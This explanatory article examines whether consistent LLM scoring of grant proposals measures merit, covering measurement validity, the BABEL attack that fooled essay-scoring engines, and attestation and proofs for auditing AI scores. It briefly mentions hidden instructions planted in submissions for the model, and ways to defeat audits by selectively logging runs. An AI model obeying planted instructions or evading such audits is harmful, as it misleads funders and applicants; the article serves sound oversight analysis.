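# Rubric validity in the automated scoring of proposals: when a consistently applied criterion measures the wrong thing

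## What is a proposal rubric, and how does a machine apply it?

A proposal rubric is a written set of criteria, with a scale and weights, that a funder uses to score applications for research or innovation money. Human experts have traditionally done the scoring, but several funders are now testing whether a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, can do part of it. A model can apply the same rubric, in the same words, to every proposal in a competition. This consistency does not ensure that the highest scores go to the proposals most worth funding, because that depends on what the rubric counts and how heavily. Specialists in measurement use the term "validity" for how well the scores identify those proposals.

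### From the call to the cut-off

A competition starts with a call, in which the funder announces the topic, the money, the deadline and the questions that applicants must answer. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees government research funding in Britain, ran open calls in 2023 for engineering and for social science. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) lists the main headings in these calls: the project's vision, the approach, data management, the team's ability to deliver, ethics, and the resources requested. Other funders also want budgets, partners' letters and reports, so a reviewer may have to gather the evidence on one heading from several documents.

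A rubric turns such headings into scored criteria. Each criterion names a quality that earns points, and a careful rubric also lists the evidence to look for. Cape Breton University's *RISE Grant Evaluation Rubric* (2025), for example, opens with a criterion for completeness, specificity and clarity, worth up to seven points. Reviewers look for objectives that fit the literature, a realistic plan, and plain language with little jargon, so good writing directly earns points.

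A scale sets the range of marks, usually with a short description, or anchor, for each. The University of South Carolina's *ASPIRE AI Research Grant Proposal Evaluation Rubric* (2025) has anchors for five levels. UKRI's reviewers use six levels. They give a 5 to an application that meets most criteria "to an excellent level" with "very minor weaknesses", and a 4 to one that meets most "to a high level" with "minor weaknesses". Two conscientious reviewers could easily disagree about which description fits.

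Weights set how much each criterion adds to the total score, but not every funder writes them down. UKRI's reviewers give a single overall mark, and UKRI (2026) announced a trial of weighted assessment only in September 2026. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), panel members give each application they discuss an overall impact score, and the agency averages these scores, according to Mondaq's *End Of The Score?* (2026). Without written weights, each reviewer has to decide privately how to balance importance against feasibility.

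The cut-off comes last. It is the point in the ranking below which the funder pays for no proposals, and it may be a fixed quality threshold or the point where the budget runs out.

### What the model receives and what it returns

An automated scorer is a language model together with its instructions and the rubric. Thelwall and colleagues printed their prompts, which makes the procedure easy to follow. They ran six freely downloadable models on 2,267 applications from four UKRI calls, inside a secure computing environment that UKRI controlled.

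The instructions told the model to act as an expert academic reviewer and listed the funder's criteria. A second message contained the six-point scale with its anchors, an instruction to allow for the fact that the proposal was written in 2023, and a requirement to give a written assessment followed by a score. The text of the proposal came at the end. Neither message assigned weights to the criteria, which left the balance between them to the model.

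A single score is unreliable because a language model's output depends partly on chance, so the same request can return a 4 one time and a 5 the next. The researchers therefore asked for a score up to ten times per proposal, varying the wording slightly, and averaged the results. Four 4s and one 5, for example, average 4.2, which is weak evidence that the proposal is slightly better than a 4.

They then discarded the averages and kept only the ranking. The models gave higher scores than people did and used far less of the scale. In the largest call, with 752 applications, the human reviewers' scores averaged 4.09 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.83. The scores from Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized model from Google, averaged 4.86 with a standard deviation of 0.25. A fixed pass mark of 4.5 would have let most applications through on Gemma's scores. Ranking avoids this problem,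 but when scores are so close together, a tenth of a point can move a proposal ahead of dozens of others.

Varapaev, Chetvergov and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, built a scorer that works in much smaller steps, and tested it on 35 applications to a foundation that funds nonprofit projects. They broke the foundation's eight criteria into 37 subcriteria and 228 single checks, such as whether the budget is consistent with the planned activities. For each subcriterion a program collects the parts of the application where the evidence ought to be. It sends them to the model with the definition of the criterion, the checklist and the scoring rules. The model returns a structured record containing a score, the evidence for it, strengths, weaknesses and a recommendation. The program then combines the subcriterion scores by a weighted average:

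score = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here each x is a score and each w is its weight. The same sum then combines the criterion scores into a total for the proposal. An expert receives the draft and the records it is based on, and can delete a claim or change a score.

The 35 applications took 2,974 requests to the model, about 85 each. The written reasons needed expert review. When the foundation's reviewers reread the applications alongside the drafts, their comments confirmed 51% of the scorer's 1,584 claims, disputed 19% and did not address the rest. These shares are approximate because a language model helped match comments to claims. One recurring fault was that the scorer gave applicants more credit for their intentions than their evidence supported.

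### Two proposals and one set of weights

Suppose a funder scores four criteria from 1 to 5 and has money for one of two proposals.

| Criterion | Weight | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 30% | 5 | 3 |
| Method | 30% | 4 | 4 |
| Feasibility | 25% | 2 | 5 |
| Clarity | 15% | 3 | 5 |
| **Weighted total** | | **3.65** | **4.10** |

Proposal A addresses a major problem, but it has a real chance of failing and its text is somewhat muddled. Proposal B, a safe and clear plan for something of middling importance, scores 0.45 higher.

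A and B score the same on method, so the other three criteria decide the result. A scores two points higher than B on importance, three lower on feasibility and two lower on clarity. It therefore wins only if twice the weight on importance exceeds three times the weight on feasibility plus twice the weight on clarity. With the weights in the table, those totals are 0.60 and 1.05, so B wins. If the funder changes the weights to 50% for importance, 30% for method and 10% each for feasibility and clarity, A scores 4.20 and B 3.70, and the funding goes to A without anyone rereading either proposal.

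The two texts cannot show which set of weights is right. Whoever chose 30% for importance and 25% for feasibility decided, before any proposal arrived, how much risk the funder should accept for a given potential benefit. Almeida (2026) argues more broadly in *Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding* that choosing which projects to support with public money helps set the direction of policy, as well as measuring how good the applications are. An automated scorer that applies the table perfectly also carries out the decision about risk built into the weights, whether or not that decision was a good one.

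### Merit and its stand-ins

Merit is the quality the funder wants to select for. The funder has to define it, and different funders will reasonably define it differently. One may want the largest likely addition to knowledge, while another may want a dependable result within two years. Proposal A may well be better under the first definition, but B is almost certainly better under the second.

Nobody can observe a proposal's merit directly when the decision is due, because the work does not exist yet. Measurement theorists use the term "construct" for an unobserved quality that a score is meant to capture. A scorer has to rely on a proxy, something observable that stands in for the construct. B's 5 for feasibility might rest on preliminary data and a detailed timetable, which suggest that the team can finish. Its 5 for clarity rests on the prose, which may be clear because of clear thinking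 or because of a good editor.

Reliability is how consistently repeated scoring of the same proposal gives the same result. If ten runs of the automated scorer all give B a total between 4.08 and 4.12, the scorer's reliability is high. Human reviewers do badly on the equivalent test, in which different people score the same proposal. Thelwall and colleagues measured agreement by rank correlation, where 0 means no relation between two orderings and 1 means the same order. Pairs of UKRI reviewers averaged 0.24. Gemma 3 27B scored nearly as high against individual reviewers, at 0.19, even though it saw only two sections of each application. Confidentiality rules also limited the experiment to models that could run offline.

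Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as merit and using it to decide funding. It depends on how the score is used. The 4.10 for proposal B might be good evidence for a funder that wants dependable results and poor evidence for one that wants breakthroughs. Agreement with human reviewers is the usual check on an automated scorer, but as Thelwall and colleagues point out, there is no gold standard for checking the reviewers either. Even later results are an imperfect guide, since a sound vaccine project can fail because of side effects that nobody could have foreseen.

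### Automated scoring in late 2026

A large part of machine scoring's appeal is that it can handle many proposals. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds research across the EU, received 7,710 applications in the early-career call that closed in October 2026, up 60% in a year, according to ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*. Wider eligibility explains some of the rise, and a former panel member also blamed AI-written applications.

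Few funders yet use machines to assess proposals. In March 2026, Sandström and Thelwall's *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* could point only to "at least one funder" that used language models to reduce reviewing. The well-documented case is the "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, whose system has no rubric, unlike the scorers described so far.

The foundation's health research programme receives 500 to 700 proposals a year from Spain and Portugal and funds roughly one in fifteen to one in twenty. About 200 outside experts score the proposals from 1 to 8, and some 80 applicants go on to interviews. The foundation wanted to spare those experts the weakest proposals. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, who include the foundation's staff and contractors, describe its method in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (2024).

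Three small language models, specialised in biomedical text, learn from the full texts of past proposals and the scores that reviewers gave them. They receive no personal details about applicants. Each model then sorts every new proposal into a bottom, middle or top class. In 2023, the bottom class meant a score below 5.54. The system flags a proposal for removal only if all three models place it in the bottom class. The models have no written criteria and classify proposals by their statistical resemblance to earlier ones, so the results reflect whatever past reviewers liked or disliked.

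Two people who have served on earlier selection committees check every flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt, the proposal goes to full peer review.

In 2022 the foundation ran the system in the background while all 546 eligible proposals went through normal review. The models flagged 116 and the checkers restored 30, so the screen would have removed 86. One of those 86 won funding. At the programme's usual success rate, 86 proposals picked at random would have included four or five winners, so the screen did find weaker proposals, at least as judged by the programme's own panels. The winner it would have removed was quite unlike the projects the programme normally funds. The checkers also looked at 13 proposals that the models had not flagged, and wrongly discarded one that later won funding, also for an unusual project.

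The system went live in 2023 and flagged 98 of 493 proposals. The checkers removed 63 of these and restored 35, one of which reached the interviews but did not win a grant. The checkers had worried beforehand that knowing about the flag would sway them, but restoring more than a third of the flagged proposals suggests that they were not simply accepting the algorithm's choices. No one knows how many of the 63 deserved funding, because no one reviewed them in full. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expected the definition of a weak proposal to include earlier discards, in which case the models would learn from mistaken removals as examples of weak proposals.

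The major concern in that account, published in 2024, was that rejected applicants had no way to appeal. Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues (2025) found in *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook for research funders, that the system was still running in 2024/25, and that applicants were told about it and could opt out.

Other funders are at the trial stage. The Estonian Research Council is comparing language models' assessments with those of human experts on projects that have already been evaluated. In ERR News' *Prorector*, the council's director, Kristiina Tõnnisson, says she hopes for first conclusions before Christmas 2026. UKRI plans a retrospective trial. CRANE (2026), a British cyber-security research network, says it may use AI in the initial assessment of proposals, while its panel keeps the final ranking.

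Some of the largest funders forbid reviewers from using AI in their assessments. The ERC (2026) bars them from using it to summarise or assess a proposal, and the NIH reminded applicants in *Apply Responsibly* (2025) that its peer reviewers may not use AI for their critiques. Digital Watch reports in *Generative AI policy updated by Australian Research Council* that the council has revised its rules for assessors.

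A funder can ban AI or set a policy on its use and still not know what its reviewers do. In February 2026 the EU Ombudsman opened an inquiry after a Polish company complained that outside experts had used AI tools unfairly in evaluating its bid for innovation funding, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Ombudsman probes risks of AI use in funding proposals evaluation*. In September the complaints commission of Croatia's national science foundation found a justified suspicion that reviewers had written their reviews with AI, srednja.hr reported in *'Packa' znanstvenicima koji ocjenjuju projekte*. A reviewer who pastes a proposal into a chatbot without telling the funder is also using an automated scorer, and the funder has not seen its instructions.

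## Why can a perfectly consistent score still be wrong?

Averaging repeated measurements removes some errors but not others. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, illustrate this with height. Someone who measures a friend many times with a ruler gets slightly different answers because the ruler tilts or the hand slips. If the measurements are too high as often as too low, their average approaches the true height. On dating websites, men and women both exaggerate their height, but men do so more often and by more, so an average over thousands of profiles would still be too high and would overstate the gap between the sexes.

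In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a critique of language models used as judges, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) draw on measurement theory to distinguish random errors, which concern reliability, from systematic errors, which concern validity. An automated scorer can make both. Averaging ten runs removes most of the random error. A systematic error that added half a point to every proposal would not change the ranking. Systematic errors are harmful when they depend on something other than the proposal's merit, such as its prose style, because they change who wins and running the model more times does not remove them.

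### Measuring something nobody can see

A score for research merit can't be checked against a better measure, because none exists. Psychologists met this problem early, with qualities such as anxiety and intelligence. Later work builds on *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, in which Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued that construct validity becomes an issue whenever people accept no single measure as fully adequate to define a quality. Research merit is such a quality, since citations, patents and a panel's opinion each capture only part of it.

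Their method is to write down what the theory of the construct predicts and then check those predictions. If a test measures proneness to anxiety, people with high scores should sweat more under the threat of failure, and their friends should rate them as tense. The scores should have little to do with social class. Predictions that hold support the claim that the test measures the construct, and repeated failures count against it. The result is always a degree of validity rather than a finding that the test "is valid".

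An instrument can become more accurate than the human judgement first used to validate it. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer. People originally judged heat by touch, and they took an interest in the expansion of mercury because it roughly agreed with touch. People then found that samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and physicists found a theory that explained why mercury expands. These findings showed that the thermometer was a better measure than touch. An automated scorer could in principle overtake human reviewers in the same way, but its scores would have to show similar regularities, and agreement with reviewers can't establish those.

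Validation also requires people to agree on what the construct means. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can persuade the second but not the first. Jacobs and Wallach list quality among the "essentially contested" constructs, which have several defensible and sometimes conflicting meanings. Two funders that define merit differently therefore cannot share a validation study, even if they use the same rubric.

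### Too narrow and too broad

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) named two main threats to construct validity. He applied his theory of validity to objects as well as people, and gave the quality of artistic products as an example, so it extends to proposals.

Underrepresentation means that the measure misses part of the construct. Proposal A, the risky project on a major problem, scored 3.65, and proposal B, the safe and clear one, scored 4.10. Suppose the funder's definition of merit includes what other researchers would gain if the project failed. A would leave behind a large public dataset whatever its main experiment showed, while B would leave very little. The rubric has no criterion for this, so A gets no credit for it. If the funder adds one worth 20%, reduces the other weights proportionally, and gives A a 5 and B a 2, then A totals 3.92 and B 3.68.

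Irrelevant variance means the measure is too broad and picks up things outside the construct. Suppose the funder keeps the original rubric and A's applicants hire an editor. A's clarity score rises from 3 to 5, which lifts its total to 3.95. If the smoother text also makes the plan look more orderly and raises the feasibility score from 2 to 3, A reaches 4.20 and beats B, even though the project has not changed.

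Messick described irrelevant variance as "excess reliable variance". It is reliable because its source, such as an editor's polish, is present on every run, so repeating the scoring does not remove it. Irrelevant variance can lower or raise scores. A school subject exam that requires difficult reading gives falsely low scores to people with limited English, and a passage that some candidates already know gives them falsely high ones. Similarly, in a grant competition, an applicant writing in a second language might score too low, and a team that includes a former panel member might score too high.

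Deciding what is irrelevant can be difficult. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge but part of what a test of broader "mathematical power" should measure. Similarly, a funder that wants its researchers to explain their results to the public could reasonably treat clear prose as part of merit, but one that wants discoveries and doesn't mind who writes them up probably should not.

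### Valid for what?

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validity as an argument. Anyone who acts on a score relies on a chain of claims, and validation means setting out the chain and looking for evidence on each claim. For a funder about to choose B over A, the chain might run like this:

1. The scorer applied the rubric correctly to both texts.
2. Another run, or a slightly reworded prompt, would give about the same totals.
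3. B's 4.10 against A's 3.65 means that B has more merit.
4. Funding the proposal with more merit is the best use of this money.

Averaging many runs only helps predict the score from another run. Remote attestation, a signed statement from secure hardware of which software and settings it loaded, helps to show that the scorer used the intended rubric. Neither is evidence that a proposal scoring 4.10 has more merit than one scoring 3.65. A funder could also accept that one proposal has more merit and still fund the other, because the stronger one would easily find money elsewhere.

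Each use of the scores requires its own validity argument. Shepard (2016) holds that validation research should be organised around particular uses, just as test design is. The same scores may be good enough to set aside the weakest fifth of the applications, with a human check, but far too coarse to choose between A and B.

### What happens when the noise goes

A small formula shows how far consistency can help. Suppose an automated scorer works like this:

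score = 0.4 × merit + 0.6 × style + noise

In this invented example, merit and style each have a variance of 1 and are independent, so a well-written proposal is no more likely than a badly written one to be a good idea. Noise is random error, drawn anew on each run, with a variance of 0.48. Because the parts are independent, the score's variance is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight. Merit contributes 0.16, style 0.36 and noise 0.48, for a total of 1.00.

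Reliability is the share of the variance that would recur on another run, which is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. The correlation between score and merit is 0.4 divided by the square root of the total variance, or 0.4 ÷ √1 = 0.40. If the funder removes all the noise, the total variance falls to 0.52 and the correlation rises to 0.4 ÷ √0.52, or about 0.55.

| | With noise | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.52 | 1.00 |
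| Correlation with merit | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Merit's share of the variance | 16% | 31% |
| Style's share of the variance | 36% | 69% |
| Chance that the higher-scoring of two proposals has more merit | 63% | 69% |
| Chance that it has the better style | 70% | 81% |

The last two rows assume that merit, style and noise all follow bell curves. Cronbach and Meehl suggested that construct validity, if it could be expressed as a number, would be the share of the variance that comes from the construct. Perfect reliability nearly doubles that share here, and averaging ten runs achieves most of the gain, bringing the correlation to 0.53. But a perfectly reliable score would still mostly measure style.

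The weight on style is 0.6 throughout, so the rise in style's share from 36% to 69% doesn't mean that the scorer has become more biased. Removing the noise makes the same bias decide the result more consistently. If two proposals have equal merit and one is a standard deviation ahead on style, the more stylish one wins about 73% of the time with the noise and every time without it. An applicant whose style scores poorly can then no longer beat an equally good but more stylish proposal by luck, and if several funders adopt the same scorer, that applicant will lose to such a proposal at all of them.

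The general rule needs one more quantity, the stable score, which is the average a proposal would get over endless runs. As long as the noise is unrelated to merit,

correlation of score with merit = correlation of stable score with merit × √reliability

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the score's correlation with merit is at most the square root of its reliability. In the example, that ceiling is √0.52, or 0.72. The actual correlation is 0.55 × 0.72, or 0.40, because the stable score itself correlates with merit at only 0.55. An unreliable score therefore cannot be highly valid, but high reliability does not guarantee validity. Even at a reliability of 1, the correlation with merit could be anything, including zero. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare a judge that is merely steady to a thermometer welded to one reading.

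Underrepresentation can make a score similarly inaccurate even when style doesn't affect it. Suppose merit consists of importance and feasibility in equal and independent parts, and a rubric measures feasibility perfectly but ignores importance. The score has no noise or contamination, but its correlation with merit is 1 ÷ √2, or about 0.71.

### One taste or many

Human reviewers have irrelevant tastes too, but one may like bold claims while another likes caution. When a funder averages their scores, these differences partly cancel, as noise does. When a single model applies a single rubric, the same biases affect every proposal in the competition, so they don't cancel.

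The same formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose each human reviewer is as poor a judge as the noisy scorer above, with a correlation of 0.40 with merit. The table gives the correlation between merit and the average score of several reviewers, depending on how much of their taste they share.

| | Tastes independent | Tastes half shared | Tastes fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
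| Average of three | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Average of ten | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The automated scorer with no noise stays at 0.55. Three reviewers with independent tastes beat it, although each of them is much noisier. When the reviewers share half the variance in their tastes, they do slightly worse than the scorer, and when they share all of it, they do clearly worse. So the case for the human panel depends heavily on how much the reviewers' tastes differ.

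*Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) reviews research on human and machine grading, including a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. One professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, and the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96, so averaging removed much of the individual error. But Nagl also cites studies in which grades rise with an answer's length, legible handwriting and legal jargon. If most graders share these preferences, averaging does not remove them, and they count as agreement in the 0.96.

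Reviewers can also pick up each other's errors. According to Nagl, graders drift towards a grade they have already seen, so if panel members read one another's scores before giving their own, the panel has fewer independent opinions than members.

A funder can't tell from reviewers' agreement which column of the table it is in. In the example, two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.16 if their tastes are independent, at 0.34 if they share half and at 0.52 if they share everything, so agreement rises as the panel gets worse at finding merit. The pairs of UKRI reviewers whose scores correlated at 0.24 might share a sound view of merit, a common prejudice or some of each. Jacobs and Wallach warn about checking one measure against another with the same flaw. Tools that predict reoffending will tend to agree if they all use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, and their agreement is falsely reassuring.

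Adding more models is unlikely to restore the variety of interpretation on a human panel. Nagl describes a study of Thai bar-exam essays in which three human examiners read an unclear grading rule in different ways. Of 26 language models, 22 scored in line with the majority's reading or close to it, and none reproduced the minority's reading, which was also defensible. In a Brazilian benchmark, the models agreed with each other almost perfectly (0.98 out of 1). The paper reports no comparison with human graders.

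Consistent scoring still has advantages. Human graders tire and become stricter or more lenient over time, and ETS has pointed to this drift as a problem that automated scoring could fix. Consistency also makes errors easier to correct, provided the funder looks for them. If a model rewards jargon in every proposal, the funder can find the pattern once and change the rubric for everyone, which is much harder with hundreds of reviewers who each have their own habits.

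### Essays that fooled the machines

Testing companies faced these problems long before language models could assess a grant proposal. E-rater, ETS's essay-scoring engine, measures features of a text such as grammar errors, sentence variety, the length and rarity of words, and signs of organisation. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) explains that a linear regression combines these features to predict the essay's score. The features are proxies for writing quality, and they work on ordinary essays because people who write well under time pressure also tend to write more.

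*Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2000) checked scores from e-rater and from human readers against signs of writing skill from outside the test. The correlations were modest and reasonably similar for the two. On essays written in good faith, then, e-rater was about as valid as the human readers it imitated.

For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), the same researchers then invited experts in writing, computing and other fields to write essays that the engine would mark too high or too low. Marks that were too high were easier to get. Some writers varied their sentences and added sophisticated words and linking phrases, while others repeated the same paragraphs over and over. According to Cahill and colleagues, repetition alone was enough to fool the engine at the time.

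ETS fixed that fault. According to a 2014 summary of the study, later versions of e-rater flag repetitive essays and send them straight to human raters. Some tricks never worked well. Cahill and colleagues describe an experiment in which replacing up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms left 80 to 90% of the scores unchanged.

The best-known attack came from Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His 2014 BABEL Generator takes a few keywords and produces grammatical nonsense full of long words. One essay on snow and holidays contains the sentence "Vacation is the most fundamental device of society". Perelman built the program to show that a writer could get a high score for any text, however incoherent, by including the right proxies. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* reports that several scoring engines gave the nonsense high marks.

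In response, Cahill and colleagues at ETS trained a classifier that distinguished BABEL essays from genuine ones without error. They then ran it on 434,656 answers from real exams, and it flagged 76. Human experts had already judged each of these unscorable or given it a mark of 1. ETS received a patent on the method in December 2023.

Perelman replied that the detector solved a problem that did not exist, because no student could use the generator in an exam. He had a point, since the detector identifies one program's output and leaves the proxies in place. Cahill and colleagues partly conceded this. They described BABEL as just one gaming strategy and urged developers to make their engines cover more of what good writing consists of, in effect treating underrepresentation as the underlying fault.

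Another safeguard was to limit the engine's role. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes a "check score" arrangement, in which the engine's score is compared with the one already assigned. Nonsense that the engine scores highly then produces a disagreement between the two scores instead of a high mark.

Language models have largely removed the weakness that BABEL exploited. They respond to a text's content as well as its surface, and a current model would almost certainly reject an essay about vacation as a device of society. Texts that are fluent and well organised but badly wrong are now the harder cases.

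Nagl describes a case from a Polish exam for the board that hears appeals over public contracts. Researchers gave a language model the examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, and asked it to grade three judgments written by other models. The model gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

Nagl warns that a badly written rubric can produce the same mistake in all the grades, which are then "consistent and wrong". One possible remedy is to define in advance which errors are fatal regardless of the text's other strengths, although nobody has tested whether that would have caught the three Polish judgments. The rubric for proposals A and B has no such rule, so a third proposal that scored 1 for a method that cannot work, but got top marks for importance, feasibility and clarity, would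 total 3.80 and rank above A.

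## What can secure hardware prove about a score?

A funder that acts on an automated score relies first on the claim that the scorer applied the intended rubric to the right text. Applicants cannot check this claim. The funder might have used an old rubric, a cheaper model or a shortened copy of the proposal, or someone might have changed the score afterwards. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes using secure hardware to check the claim while keeping the funder's model and rubric hidden from applicants. The paper presents a design but does not report a working system.

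### Hashes, signatures and enclaves

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Bicakci uses SHA-3-256, which turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A funder can therefore publish the hash of its rubric in March and prove in October that it used the same rubric, without publishing the text.

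A digital signature shows who signed a record and that nobody has changed it since. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software computes the signature from the record and the private key, and anyone can check it with the public key. If someone changes a score in the record from 3 to 4, the check fails.

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which derives a private key from them, and publishes certificates that authenticate the matching public keys. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so a cloud company that inspected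 the memory would find only scrambled data.

Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what software the enclave is running. The system hashes each layer of the software before running it. The chip then signs a report containing these hashes, which together make up the "measurement", and a fresh random number supplied by the person checking. The random number prevents the operator from passing off an old report as a new one.

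A measurement identifies software but doesn't show that it deserves trust. Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, in *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, point out that experts still find critical faults in code years after its release. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) also treats attestation alone as too little evidence for most users, and recommends opening systems to outside scrutiny. Attestation can likewise identify a rubric inside an enclave, but it doesn't show that the rubric deserves trust.

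### From the submitted file to the public log

Bicakci's process has five steps, and the first takes place outside the enclave.

1. A program hashes the submitted file exactly as it arrived. It then makes a clean text version, without metadata, comments or hidden layers, and hashes that too. The cleaning is partly a defence against hidden instructions to the model, and the program records anything suspicious.
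2. The enclave starts, and the processor measures and signs the model, the rubric, the instructions and the software that runs them. An independent verifier compares the measurement with a manifest, a public list of hashes of the approved settings. The funder signed this list when it adopted the policy.
3. Software in the enclave checks the clean text against its logged hash, combines it with the instructions and the rubric, and runs the model. The model returns a score for each criterion, written reasons, an estimate of its uncertainty and a list of weaknesses.
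4. Before anything leaves the enclave, the software puts the hashes, the measurement, the output and a timestamp from a trusted authority into one record and signs it. The signing key exists only for that session, and the attestation report ties it to that enclave.
5. The funder adds the record to a log in which any later change or deletion is detectable.

The human panel receives the record alongside the original proposal. It makes the final decision and stores it separately from the model's output.

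An auditor who has the record, the manifest and the chip maker's certificates can then make five checks.

| Check | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|
| The chip maker's certificates support the attestation signature | The report did not come from genuine secure hardware |
| The measurement matches the manifest | The scorer used an unapproved model, rubric or set of instructions |
| The output matches its hash | Someone changed the scores or reasons afterwards |
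| The file hash matches the file in the funder's submission system | The funder scored a different file |
| The timestamp is genuine and earlier than any complaint | Someone made the record after the dispute began |

None of these checks compares the clean text with the original. Bicakci says elsewhere in the paper that an auditor can verify the cleaning, presumably by repeating it and comparing the hashes. But even a correct cleaning keeps only the readable text and the section structure. If a proposal relies on diagrams, the model would score it without them, and all five checks would still pass.

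The checks also don't show how often the scorer ran. Since a model's scores vary from run to run, an official who favoured an applicant could run the scorer ten times and log only the best result, and that record would still be genuine. Trask and colleagues cite a similar case from AI testing, in which a developer tried 27 private versions of its model on a public ranking and published only the highest-scoring one. To prevent this, a funder could fix the number of runs in advance and log every one.

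### All checks pass for A and B

If the checks pass, the auditor knows that this model applied this rubric to this file and that nobody altered the output. Bicakci acknowledges that the model may still be poorly calibrated, the rubric may contain flawed criteria or favour certain styles of proposal, and the training data may carry biases about institutions, languages or groups of people. Bicakci writes that rubric design remains "a human responsibility outside the technical trust boundary", meaning that the hardware and cryptography cannot verify it.

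Proposals A and B show the limits of what secure hardware can prove. Suppose the funder's manifest contains the hash of the original rubric and the measured program calculates the weighted total inside the enclave. If the total were calculated elsewhere, the record would cover the separate scores but not their sum. B gets 4.10 and A gets 3.65. A's team appeals, arguing that the rubric penalizes risk too heavily. The auditor makes the five checks, and they all pass.

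Suppose the funder had adopted the alternative weights, which favour importance. The manifest would contain a different hash, and A would win by 4.20 to 3.70. The auditor's five checks would all pass again. Since the audit passes under both rubrics, passing can't be evidence that either one is better. The auditor's tools therefore can't resolve the complaint from A's team, which is about the choice of weights.

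The same is true of the third proposal, which has a method that cannot work but received top marks for everything else. The enclave would accurately record its score of 3.80.

### Would a mathematical proof do better?

Attestation requires trust in the chip maker. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by using mathematics to convince someone that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. In *Confidential Computing Proofs*, Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues give the example of Alice, who wants to rent Bob's sailboat. Bob requires renters to be at least 30 and to have a suitable licence, enough money for the rental, and either insurance or the means to do without it. Alice can prove that she meets these conditions without disclosing her age or bank balance.

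Alice's proof can't show that 30 is a sensible minimum age. Bob chose that number, and she could prove just as rigorously that she is over 25. According to Russinovich and colleagues, both kinds of proof start from a property the two sides have agreed on, which the person relying on the proof has to review independently.

For an automated scorer, the proof would establish that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input, which includes the rubric. A funder could therefore prove both that the scorer gave B 4.10 under one set of weights and that it gave A 4.20 under the other. A mathematical proof is stronger than a chip maker's certificate, but it still establishes only that the computation took place as described.

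Until recently, the more obvious objection was the amount of computation required, which Bicakci considered too great for large language models in April 2026. By November, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) had proved the outputs of a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on a single graphics processor. That model is slightly larger than Gemma 3 27B, which scored the UKRI applications. The proof for a text of 16,384 tokens (word fragments) took 398 seconds. At that speed, proving one scoring run for each of the 752 applications in UKRI's largest call would take about three and a half days.

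Sable is not zero-knowledge, and roughly 20,000 of its proofs would reveal the model's weights, so it suits models that anyone can download. It also proves a whole-number version of the model, which is somewhat less accurate than the original. FlashProve, an Anthropic system that Solberg compares with Sable, hides the weights and handles a 400-billion-parameter model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at about 71 to 93 times what a standard installation needs to process the input. Across published systems, proving takes roughly 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026).

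Sable has one advantage over Bicakci's design. Its proof covers the model's random choices, which depend on a number the client supplies. If an auditor supplied that number, a funder could not keep rerunning the scorer until it liked the result.

### What the guarantee is good for

If an official changed the weights after reading the applications to help a favoured applicant, the attested measurement would no longer match the manifest. Raising A's feasibility score from 2 to 4 after scoring would put A just ahead of B, at 4.15, but it would also invalidate the signature. Nobody can make these checks on a human reviewer who weighs the criteria privately and gives one overall mark.

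The record also lets an appeals body ask for the rubric, hash it and confirm that it is the one that decided the case. The appeals body can then recalculate the ranking under other weights, and the funder cannot claim that the scorer used a different version. Because the manifest contains only hashes, applicants who never see the rubric can tell that it stayed the same but not what it rewards.

Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the funder maintains the manifest, and would prefer a regulator, a standards body or a group of interested organisations to do so. A funder that kept its own manifest could approve a new rubric just before scoring, or a special one for a single applicant, and all five checks would still pass.

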